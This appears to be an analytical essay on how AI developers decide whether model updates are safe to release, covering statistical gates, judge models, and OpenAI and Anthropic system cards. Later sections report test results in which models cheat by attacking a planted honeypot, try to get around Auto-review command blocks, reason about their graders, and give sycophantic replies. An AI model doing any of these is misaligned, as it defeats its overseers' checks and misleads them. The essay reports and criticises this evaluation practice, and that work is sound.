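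In a test of text classifiers, a much larger regression accompanied a rise in accuracy. *Alteron* includes a check that adding extra spaces to a sentence doesn't change a model's answer. After one round of retraining, accuracy on the original sentences rose from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 examples whose originals both versions classified correctly, the share that passed the check fell from 69% to 45%, and the gate blocked the release.

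Averages across categories can mislead too. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The average of its three safety scores rose from 71.4 to 83.6, but only because political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3, and the score on adversarial testing fell from 95.9 to 93.4, which means about 60% more failures. A company worried mainly about attackers would have done better with the original model.

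Some changed answers are only noise. To measure that noise, *SafeStart* (2026) reruns a model with the prompts in a different order and counts how many safety labels change. It counts a modified model as unusually changeable only if significantly more labels change than in a rerun. If rerunning the baseline changes 30 labels out of 500, then 32 changes after an update are not evidence that the update had an effect.

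### "No significant difference" is weaker than "no worse"

Developers often report that a new model showed no statistically significant difference from the old one. A small test will nearly always give that result, because it can detect only large differences. A non-inferiority test instead requires the developer to first choose a margin, the largest drop in safety it would accept, and then show that the true drop is very probably smaller.

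The observed drop is d = (b − c) / N, where N is the number of items. Its standard error is approximately

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)² / N] / N

and the largest plausible drop, at 95% confidence, is d + 1.645 × SE. The candidate is non-inferior if this figure is below the margin. The formula is rough when b and c are small, and *SafeStart* uses a more accurate interval. With a margin of three percentage points, four invented results would come out like this:

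| Items | Newly unsafe (b) | Newly safe (c) | One-sided p for a regression | Largest plausible drop | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 7.9 points | Not shown |
| 500 | 14 | 5 | 0.032 | 3.2 points | Not shown |
| 500 | 12 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.3 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 140 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.7 points | Yes |

With 100 test items, a developer could truthfully report no significant difference even though the update might be almost eight points less safe. With 10,000 items, the update is almost certainly less safe, but by so little that it still meets the margin. A decline that small may be acceptable for rude language but not for advice on suicide.

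The margin has to suit the baseline failure rate as well as the harm. A three-point rise in failures is modest for a model that fails 20% of a hard test, but for a model that fails 1%, it would mean four times as many unsafe answers.

*SafeStart* uses both kinds of test for different claims. Many large models are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text, and using fewer of them makes the model cheaper to run. The researchers use McNemar's test to check whether the version that uses fewer experts is less safe than the original. They also propose a repair, which they accept as non-inferior only if the largest plausible increase in unsafe answers over the original is below three points. This is a good arrangement because each claim needs positive evidence, so neither can succeed just because the test was too small.

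An even stricter gate requires proof of improvement. In *TestPrism* (2026), a new strategy for an AI agent replaces the old one only if it does significantly better on 100 reserved tasks. The chosen strategy passed with a one-sided p-value of 0.006, but the researchers acknowledge that 100 tasks may be too few to confirm small improvements. For safety, non-inferiority is a more practical standard. Developers usually change a model to make it more capable or cheaper, so requiring a significant safety improvement would block most updates, including harmless ones.

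### Thirty tests at once

A safety suite usually covers many categories, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs 30 independent tests at the 5% level on a model that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. On average, one or two categories will appear worse.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. *SafeStart* uses Holm's method for its main comparisons. With 30 tests, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. If it is below that threshold, the developer compares the next with 0.05/29, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. The regression with b = 14 and c = 5 would no longer count, because at least 17 of the 19 changed answers would have to be newly unsafe.

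That protects the developer from blocking a good model but lets more bad ones through. In medicine, where a false positive can mean a useless drug, the trade is often worthwhile. In a release gate, the developer can first respond to an alarm with fairly little effort by running the flagged categories again on fresh items, and a false alarm will usually disappear. It therefore makes more sense to use a loose threshold to decide what to retest and a strict one for the final decision.

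Requiring non-inferiority in every category makes it hard for a worse model to pass, but also for an unchanged one. A model that is truly worse in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many categories there are. An unchanged model with a 90% chance of passing each of 30 independent tests has only about a 4% chance of passing them all. A developer who wants this much protection needs either much larger tests or a short list of categories in which it requires proof of non-inferiority.

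If a team tries 20 versions of an update and keeps the one with the best safety score, part of that score is luck. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of gates for model updates that includes a clinical example, therefore separates the data used to choose a candidate from the data used to judge it. Under a similar rule in *TestPrism*, a team whose chosen strategy fails may not keep searching with the same 100 tasks.

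*BRIDGE* also describes how to reduce human labeling by having people label only the items where the candidate and baseline give different results. This suits the paired test well, since the other items don't affect the p-value.

Many small losses, each tolerable on its own, can add up to a slow decline that researchers who study the approval of medical devices call "bio-creep". A developer can guard against it by comparing each candidate with both the current version and an older reference version.

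### The choice of judge matters more than the choice of test

All these calculations start from "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which a judge model usually assigns. In *SURE* (ICML 2026), Han, Jung and Lee measured how much the release decision depends on the judge. Their procedure fixes the test items and the judge before the comparison, counts b and c, and applies an exact paired test. The outcome is to release the update, block it, or escalate the case to someone else. They ran the test on 10 pairs of models with each of 12 judges, and it blocked the update in 56 of the 120 decisions.

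When Han and colleagues replaced the exact test with other paired tests, the decision stayed the same in 95 of 96 comparisons. The choice of judge affected the decision much more. For one pair of models, none of the 12 judges would have blocked the update, and for another pair, 11 would have.

For at least six of the 10 pairs, at least one judge would have blocked the update and at least one would have let it through, so a developer with those models could have got either answer by changing the judge. We know this because there were 56 blocks in total and no pair was blocked by more than 11 judges, which means five pairs could account for at most 55. The range alone doesn't prove that the judges disagreed, because some updates may have been worse than others.

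Even a judge that makes few mistakes can hide a regression. In the test with 14 newly unsafe answers and five newly safe ones, a judge that mislabeled 2% of all answers at random would create about 19 extra changes, split evenly between the two directions. The developer would then see roughly 23 newly unsafe answers and 14 newly safe ones. The p-value would rise from 0.032 to about 0.09, and the regression would no longer be statistically significant.

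A judge's verdicts need to be checked against human labels as well as for consistency between runs. Han and colleagues had five people label 300 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. The people agreed closely with one another (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their labels showed that some judges were consistent but uninformative. In an extreme case, a judge that calls every answer safe is perfectly consistent, but b and c are always zero, so no update ever fails. Han and colleagues therefore attach an audit card to each decision, with the paired counts, the judge's settings, the results under other tests and the comparison with human labels. System cards would be much easier to check if they included the same information.

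Some judges are inconsistent. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge model without setting a temperature, so the supplier silently used its default of 1.0, which allows a lot of randomness. As a result, borderline answers passed in one run and failed in an identical one. Tamba found that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the verdicts fully reproducible, though many developers assume it does.

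A judge model may also apply the definition of safety it learned in training instead of the developer's. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judge models, some general and some built for safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned. This is a problem whenever a developer changes its policy. If the developer allows more explicit fiction, for instance, the judge may keep marking it as unsafe, and a new model that follows the policy will then seem less safe than the one it replaces.

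Software that reads the verdicts can also introduce errors. *SafeStart* counts a verdict as safe if its software can't parse it. This affected only one of 213,816 verdicts from its main judge, so the results are sound. But that verdict was the letter "m" followed by the word "unsafe", and a gate with many such errors would make models look safer than they were.

### GPT-5.6 and the self-harm test

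On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been ChatGPT's default model, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for this update, compares Sol with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The scores are the share of answers that were not unsafe:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Unsafe answers | Significant drop? |
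|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 | 3.3% to 9.9% | Yes |
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.937 | 0.934 | 6.3% to 6.6% | No |
| Self-harm, with images | 0.938 | 0.923 | 6.2% to 7.7% | No |
| Self-harm, users under 18 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 2.3% to 1.3% | No |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 3.0% to 8.6% | Yes |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 17.3% to 23.5% | Yes |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 5.7% to 9.4% | No |

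In the simulated conversations, another model plays a difficult user and adapts to what the tested model writes, so each conversation can develop differently and imitates a long exchange better than a fixed prompt does. The share of unsafe replies tripled. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant regression but released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the simulated and real-user results differed.

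Three significant regressions are probably not all false alarms. OpenAI reported 21 comparisons of this kind for Sol. If it used an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, about one in 40 unchanged categories would look significantly worse by chance, or an average of about 0.5 across the 21 comparisons. The chance of three or more would be about 1.5%, assuming the tests were independent.

There is a reasonable case for the release. Like OpenAI's other hard tests, the simulations don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's hard prompts predicted the direction of large changes in real misbehaviour only about half the time. The other three self-harm tests showed no significant drop. Keeping the old model would also have meant forgoing improvements that protect people. Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on OpenAI's difficult prompts, including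 medical ones, and its score on a test of help for clinicians rose from 38.4 to 54.0.

The baseline was also unusually high. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.839 on the simulated self-harm conversations at release, 0.852 after its May update, and 0.967 after its June update, about six weeks before GPT-5.6 replaced it. Sol's 0.901 was lower than the June version's score but higher than the two earlier ones, so OpenAI would have reported an improvement if it had compared Sol with the May version.

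The results from real users are hard to evaluate because OpenAI published no figures. Suppose each model wrote 100,000 replies in the trial, including 10 harmful ones about self-harm (invented figures). The observed rate would not have increased, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still have more than doubled, though not tripled. A much smaller trial would have ruled out very little. A finding of "no increase" also doesn't establish non-inferiority, which requires a test against a stated margin.

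The trial may also have missed a decline where safety matters most, in long conversations with people in crisis. These are a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic, so a model could get worse in them without visibly changing the average. The simulations are designed to test these conversations. The other self-harm tests don't contradict the simulations, because OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last reply in a conversation, while the simulations count unsafe replies at any point.

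In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o because users in a live trial liked it, although expert testers had doubts. The evidence in August 2026 was better, since OpenAI looked for harmful responses instead of counting thumbs-up ratings. But it again gave a live trial more weight than a pre-release warning. OpenAI may well have been right about the average user, but the published evidence is too limited to justify the decision for people at risk of suicide. OpenAI could have strengthened that evidence by publishing how many conversations the trial covered, how many bad responses each model gave, and how large an increase would have stopped the launch.

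OpenAI also had options between releasing GPT-5.6 and holding it back. *BRIDGE* describes a method that certifies a candidate model separately for each kind of input and falls back to the current model for inputs where certification fails. With this method, OpenAI could have used GPT-5.6 for most conversations and kept the June model for those that turned to self-harm. That would have required running two models and recognising such conversations early, which is difficult but may be feasible for a company that already filters conversations for other risks.

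OpenAI handled the other two regressions differently. For sexual content, it relied on an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic material from users. For gore, it mentioned extra protection only for users it believes are under 18, so adults apparently got the less restrained model. This order of priorities is defensible because graphic violence in text does less harm than bad advice on suicide.

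OpenAI said less about Luna's results. Luna scored 0.911 in the simulated self-harm conversations, also well below 0.967, but OpenAI discussed the regression only for Sol. For gore, OpenAI reported that all the models except Luna performed comparably, but only the table shows that Luna had improved, from 0.827 to 0.865.

### What small categories hide

OpenAI found no significant change in the extremism score, although it fell from 0.943 to 0.906. The card doesn't give the number of test items, but the scores suggest there were 53. The six models in OpenAI's table have only three different extremism scores, 0.906, 0.925 and 0.943, which match 48, 49 and 50 safe answers out of 53 after rounding. The hate scores fit a test with 57 items in the same way. A multiple of 53 would also fit the extremism scores, but so few distinct values would be unlikely in a large test.

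If the inference is right, Sol gave five unsafe answers about extremism and the baseline gave three. That difference could easily be chance, and so could a much larger one. For the decline to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided paired test, Sol would have to fail at least five items that the baseline passed and fix none of the baseline's failures. That would raise the number of unsafe answers from three to eight and lower the score to 0.849. A two-sided test would require six new failures.

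A result of "no significant difference" in this category therefore gives OpenAI little reason to think that the model stayed the same. About 50 items might have been enough when models failed a third of them, but now that models fail around one in 20, measuring a change takes many more.

OpenAI's new tests for users under 18 raise the same doubt about an apparent improvement. The score for eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences in this group of tests. With more than about 50 independent prompts, a gain that large would normally be significant, so either the test is very small or OpenAI meant the remark to cover only some of the categories. If the test is too small to confirm a 17-point gain, it would also fail to detect a 10-point loss.

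Bio-creep can go unnoticed even in a larger category. The score for sexual content involving minors was 0.991 after the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant, 0.939 after the June update and 0.922 for Sol. OpenAI reported no significant difference between the last two, but the share of unsafe answers had risen from 0.9% in May to 7.8% for Sol. The share was 17.1% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, so the May score may have been unusually good, or OpenAI may have given up some caution to reduce refusals. A comparison with the best previous version would have drawn attention to this increase and required only one more column of p-values.

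### Fixed limits for dangerous abilities

For the most severe risks, OpenAI relied mostly on fixed thresholds. It treats a model as having "High" biological capability if the model can give meaningful help to a novice, and it uses experts' scores to set the test thresholds. Sol exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, so it got the same safeguards as the earlier GPT-5.6 models. This decision was easy because OpenAI could apply the safeguards without proving that the model was dangerous.

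OpenAI also used the thresholds to skip a test. The higher "Critical" level in biology depended on a majority of three tests, and Sol scored below the threshold on the first two, so the third could not change the outcome. OpenAI didn't run any of its tests of AI self-improvement because it considered Sol's general abilities similar to those of the July version. It ran the cybersecurity tests on a near-final snapshot and reported that it added no training meant to improve cyber skills after that.

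These shortcuts are sensible for a modest update, but they only show whether the model has crossed a threshold. They would not reveal a change in how readily it misuses its abilities. OpenAI tested for that separately, by measuring refusals. On cybersecurity requests taken from real use, Sol's score rose from 0.981 in July to 0.999 in August. On synthetic requests, it fell from 0.998 to 0.982, or about nine times as many unsafe answers. OpenAI did not comment on either change.

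### The regressions in Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two months after Anthropic had published the card for its baseline, Claude Opus 5. The summary of the new Anthropic card names several things that got worse:

- Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to slightly fewer single requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.
- It did worse in long conversations about tracking and surveillance.
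- It did worse in long conversations about influence operations.
- It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when it worked as an agent.

It handled long conversations about biological weapons better, and its results on child safety and mental health were comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic described the overall results of these usage-policy, wellbeing and bias tests as "broadly comparable" to the baseline.

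The wording is fair as an average, but the average is of limited use to someone a stalker is trying to find. A reader would want to know how large each drop was compared with its margin of error. In the summary, Anthropic reported that the slight decline for election integrity was within the margin, but gave no such comparison for surveillance or influence operations.

The evidence on influence operations may also be weak. If Anthropic used the same 16 scenarios as for Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier, a cautious test would compare the two models scenario by scenario. The one-sided p-value would fall below 5% only if results got worse on at least 12 of the 16 scenarios and better on the rest. So the drop could be partly chance, and an equally large improvement could be chance too.

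Anthropic also tested how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found it more capable than Opus 5. This makes the regression more important, because a model that is better at running such a campaign and less likely to behave well in conversations about one is riskier than either result alone suggests.

The safety summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the improvements first, opening with the best results of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. It also resisted prompt injection better than Opus 5, although the model's card reports that it was more likely than earlier models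 to follow some malicious instructions.

Those gains may be the most important ones for a company that lets Claude work unsupervised. But they mostly concern what the model does on its own initiative, while the regressions concern what it does for a user who wants to hurt someone. Progress on the first doesn't make up for a decline in the second, because different people are harmed. Anthropic relies mainly on safeguards around the model to protect against malicious users, but it ran the agent tests without them. It deployed Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards of its Fable models and temporarily made its cyberattack filters more cautious. The summary mentions no comparable measures for surveillance or influence operations.

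The announcement also says that outside organisations, including METR, tested the model before release. That testing has little bearing on any of the regressions. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and studied how much Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

Neither company published the rule it used to decide that its regressions were acceptable. OpenAI reported which drops were statistically significant and gave a reason for overriding the worst one, but left out the number of test items. Anthropic described its regressions in words in the summary and weighed them against improvements elsewhere. Outsiders can dispute OpenAI's decision more precisely because OpenAI stated what evidence had changed its mind.

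## Autumn 2026: How developers keep system cards current between versions

A reader following a model through its updates has to find every document that covers it and work out which scores can be compared. For GPT-6 Luna, a small, low-cost model, OpenAI published at least three such documents in 37 days. It first reported Luna's test results in an appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later it published a joint update for Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and at the end of October it published one for Luna alone. OpenAI's index of these documents, *Deployment safety*, lists the last one as an addendum to the "GPT-6 Luna System Card", although Luna's first results are in Astra's card.

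These are the main documents and edits for OpenAI's general-purpose models from June to November 2026:

| Date | Document or edit |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Preview card for GPT-5.6, released to selected partners |
| July 9 | Full card for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| August 3 | New passage in the GPT-5.6 card |
| August 6 | Update for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |
| September 3 | Full card for GPT-6 Astra |
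| September 9, 22 and 29 | Edits to the Astra card, including appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a new product |
| October 7 | Update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| October 26 | Addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| October 29 | Addendum for GPT-6 Luna |
| November 17 | Full card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

### Addenda and dated updates

An addendum lets a developer report new results without repeating what has stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI referred readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards and reported new scores on its baseline safety tests. Those tests included mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI had recently added to its standard review before deployment.

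OpenAI had introduced the new tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which identifies the two versions of GPT-5 it compares by date, August 15 and October 3. More than 170 mental health experts had helped the company improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%. But it published the addendum on October 27, so people had been using the new version for 24 days before they could read the new version's test results.

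An addendum can also be nearly as comprehensive as a full system card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes sections on training data, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment. The word "addendum" therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI retested or imply that the model is a version of the one in the original card.

The choice of tests varies too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October 7 update, has sections on MentalHealthBench and on a deception test called Blocker Deception, neither of which was listed in the contents of the September Astra card. The October 7 update has no section on harmful requests to agents or on whether the model cheats during difficult hacking tasks. The Terra addendum, published 19 days later, covers both. OpenAI may have had good reasons to skip some tests for a modest update, but readers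 can't assume that two documents published in the same month cover the same risks.

Sometimes one name refers to two models. From August 6, ChatGPT's ordinary chats used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work kept the old one. OpenAI called them the August and July versions. The card makes the difference clear enough, but a customer who reports a problem with "GPT-5.6 Sol" also has to say which product they were using.

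The same document has the best version history in OpenAI's cards. Its main table has separate columns for the original release of GPT-5.5 Instant and its May and June updates. On requests for help with violent crime, OpenAI reported safe-response scores of 0.913, 0.959 and 0.967 for the three versions. Because the scores are in one table, readers don't have to wonder whether the test changed between updates.

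### Six entries in the GPT-6 Astra change log

OpenAI kept editing the Astra card after publication and put a log of the changes at the top. The log had six entries by the end of September.

In the first, from September 9, OpenAI explained what its alignment tests could show and identified those it had built after Astra's training ended, but changed no scores. It also explained how one test related to the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. In this test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target, a honeypot, in the surrounding test equipment. A model that attacked the honeypot was cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

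OpenAI said it had not trained Astra on similar honeypots, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks. It warned that the test used only two planted services and that finding no failures did not prove the model reliable elsewhere. These caveats are substantial, and someone who read the card in its first six days could have seen the same result of zero failures without knowing how far to trust it.

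The second entry, also from September 9, concerned metagaming, a model's reasoning about its graders or monitors. OpenAI renamed the section "Verbalized Metagaming" to emphasise that it had measured only what the model wrote down. It also distinguished metagaming from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. It added examples and removed a chart comparing the measures, "to reduce confusion". Recording the removal was good practice, but the log doesn't include the chart's figures, so readers today can't judge whether the chart was confusing.

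On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of tests of how well a model answers medical questions, because the original run had been misconfigured. The corrected card gives Astra 64.7 on the version for clinicians, 4.2 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the log nor the note in the health section gives the old score, so readers can't tell whether the mistake had raised or lowered it, or by how much. OpenAI also didn't explain the misconfiguration.

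The wrong figures were public for 19 days, including Astra's launch, when interest in the card was probably highest. Articles from that period may quote scores that no longer match the card. OpenAI also published the card as a PDF dated September 3, so anyone who kept a copy should be able to find the original values.

One of the other two September 22 entries recorded the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In the other, OpenAI warned that it had changed some of its alignment tests and that Astra's scores on the new versions were in that appendix. The main text still has the old scores.

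The last entry, from September 29, added an appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Dots run on Astra, so there was no new model to document. But each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, which it can use to do damage that a chatbot can't. A company that wrote system cards only for new weights would have had nowhere to report that risk.

The log is good overall because every entry has a date and OpenAI repeats the most important notes beside the passages they affect. Its main weakness is that it describes corrections without giving the old values. A line such as "HealthBench Professional, Astra: old score, new score" would take a minute to write and let everyone who had used the old score judge whether the correction mattered.

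Readers can also use outside tools that compare saved copies of a web page. ConductAtlas tracks OpenAI's page for the GPT-5.5 card, which the company updated a day after publication to describe safeguards for API customers. Its comparison of two later copies showed one sentence removed and two modified, a change it rated low severity. The change seems to have mostly affected which other documents the page linked to. Such a tool could catch an edit that a developer forgot to log, but a person still has to decide whether the edit matters.

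### Why the same name can have different scores

The Astra card shows why OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across cards. It lists two different scores for one model on what looks like the same test.

The test concerns Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky commands and can block them. OpenAI starts each run just after Auto-review has blocked a command and counts how often the tested model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the main text and 7.3% on the updated test, in an appendix added 19 days later. Its rate of attacks on the honeypot also rose, from 55.4% to 59.6%.

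On the same version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol ignored a refusal 1.7 times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna appears only in the appendix, with 4.3%. Comparing that figure with Sol's 5% in the main text, which comes from a different version of the test, would make the two models look about equally likely to ignore a refusal. OpenAI made the correct comparison possible by rerunning the older models when it changed the test. This takes extra computing time, but without it the appendix would have been misleading.

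Developers also change how they define their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merged the "harassment" test into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". Readers who know about the renaming can still compare results with earlier cards, because the test itself stayed the same. The merger causes a bigger problem because neither of the two old series can continue. Two months later, OpenAI's Astra card described the company's main safety measure as covering a model's actions as well as its answers, so a model could now fail by doing something harmful even if its written reply was harmless.

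Test scores also depend on how much reasoning the model is set to use. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings available in the product, because most people use those, and ran its tests of dangerous abilities at the highest. Many of the alignment results for Astra come from tests at maximum effort. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" means little unless the reader knows the setting.

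OpenAI warns that the columns for older models may show later versions, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra card could mean either the July version or the August one. It was probably the July version, at least in the test of refusals for cyberattacks. The Astra card lists Sol at 0.983 on requests from real chats and 0.998 on synthetic tasks. Those scores almost exactly match the July version's and differ from the August version's. OpenAI could have made this clear by adding the month to the column heading.

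### One health test in three cards

HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, is one of the easier measures to follow. OpenAI adjusts its scores because longer answers have more chances to earn points. If L is the average length of a model's answers in characters, then

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (L − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 64.1 in July, with answers averaging 3,228 characters. The penalty is 3.6 points, which leaves 60.5. These are the adjusted scores in three successive cards:

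| Model | July card | August update | September card, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | | |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | 38.4 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 44.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 54.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 64.7 |

The 54.0 belongs to the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5.5 Instant's 38.4. Anyone who followed GPT-5.6 Sol by name would think that it got worse in August and recovered in September. OpenAI doesn't make clear how much reasoning the models did in the August health tests, so the 6.5-point gap between the July and August versions of Sol may come partly from that setting and partly from the model.

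The July and September figures for older models match exactly, including average answer length, so OpenAI almost certainly copied the July results instead of testing the models again. This means readers can safely compare Astra's 64.7 with the July scores if nothing else about the test changed. The match also shows that OpenAI's general warning about later versions doesn't apply to every row of every table.

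The adjustment can change a comparison considerably. GPT-5.1's raw score was 3.0 points lower than GPT-5's, but the adjustment widened the gap to 6.6 points because GPT-5.1's answers were about a third longer. OpenAI publishes the raw score, the average length and the formula, so readers can recalculate the old results if OpenAI changes the penalty. Few of the safety scores in these cards come with enough information to do that.

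### Retired tests

OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests from the Astra card as saturated, and one of them, Connectors, clearly was. GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9% of the attacks, GPT-5.2 Thinking 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 all of them. All three GPT-5.6 models scored at least 99.9%, so the test could no longer show which of them was best.

The other test, which hides stronger attacks in search results and the output of other tools, is a less obvious case. Scores had risen from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Luna still scored 89.7% in July, failing to resist about one attack in ten. Astra may well have scored close to 100%, but OpenAI didn't publish the result, so readers can't tell whether the remaining weakness is gone.

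The replacement tests use GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to invent new attacks. OpenAI first reported them in the passage it added to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, so the GPT-5.6 models have scores on both the old and the new tests. This is a good way to change tests because readers can see how the same models did on each, although they can't convert an old score into a new one from so few models.

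Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on the new test of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%, which means the rate of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. It scored 99.99% on the companion test, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated. The new tests may therefore be useful for only one or two generations of models, and a history of prompt injection covering several years would have to combine short, overlapping series of results.

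OpenAI handled the original HealthBench better. It believes frontier models are close to the best score the test can reliably measure, so it recommends the Professional version instead, but it still publishes scores for both. Rerunning an old test takes little work compared with running a whole safety suite. A developer could at least report the new model's score in the card that announces the test's retirement.

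### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The cards discussed so far are each intended to show both how a model behaves and whether the company's overall precautions are good enough. Since version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic has assessed overall risk separately in Risk Reports, which the policy calls for every three to six months. A Risk Report is meant to explain how the abilities of Anthropic's models, the ways they might cause a catastrophe and the company's safeguards relate to one another.

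Each system card still contains the test results for one release, including those on catastrophic risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than the models in the last Risk Report, Anthropic has committed to discussing, in the system card or elsewhere, how the new model changes the report's analysis.

There is a good case for this division. Anthropic's server security and user monitoring protect every model, so describing them again with each release would waste effort and lengthen cards that are already long. A catastrophe may also depend on several models and products together, which no single card covers.

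The drawback is that the overall assessment can fall behind new releases. Between June and mid-November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Under a six-month schedule, a Risk Report finished just before the first release could still have been the latest report after the last one. A reader of the Fable 5.2 card would then have had to work out how far the report's conclusions about older models still applied.

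The requirement to discuss significantly more capable models is supposed to prevent this. Anthropic must compare the new model with those in its last report, so a series of small improvements should eventually count, much as they did under the old rule about a fourfold increase in effective compute. But the old rule set a numerical threshold, while "significantly" leaves the decision to Anthropic. Mowshowitz's complaint about the unstated biological threshold for Fable 5.2 also applies here. Anthropic's judgements may be sound, but nobody else can predict them from the test scores.

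The division would work better if every system card named the Risk Report it relied on and listed which of the report's conclusions the new model had changed, even if there were none. This would take one paragraph and leave a record of each judgement, which would be useful if a series of seemingly slight improvements between models later proved significant.

### Reviews before staff use a model

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model to the public, but their own staff have often been using the model for some time by then. This matters more now that models work as agents, because an agent that writes code inside the company may have access to internal systems and can do damage there before any customer has seen it.

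OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for internal use of Astra because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The company added a two-stage gate. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI encrypted the model's saved versions, limited access to them, and monitored all work in which the model used tools. The monitoring system can alert staff, who can stop a task. OpenAI paused noncompliant work until it met the new requirements.

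This account of what happens before a launch is fuller than the public used to get, but OpenAI doesn't name the tests that could have blocked Astra or the scores it needed. The card reports several alignment tests, including two that OpenAI built after training had ended, and any of them might have been part of the gate. Without knowing which tests counted and what scores were required, readers can't tell whether Astra passed easily or barely.

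In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI made such reviews part of its general process. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe. A safety case could be easier to keep current than a card because it connects each conclusion to its evidence. If the company finds that a test was misconfigured, as HealthBench was, it can look up which conclusions depended on that test.

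OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the internal deployment of both its models, so the practice has continued. But the public still learns about an internal review only when the model comes out. If a candidate failed and OpenAI abandoned it, there would probably be no card. A report on a fixed schedule, like Anthropic's, could cover abandoned models too.

### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

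The most useful feature of Google's May 2025 revision of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card is that it shows which tests the company repeated. Readers can't tell from a number alone whether a developer reran a test or, as OpenAI apparently did with HealthBench, reused an old result for a new version.

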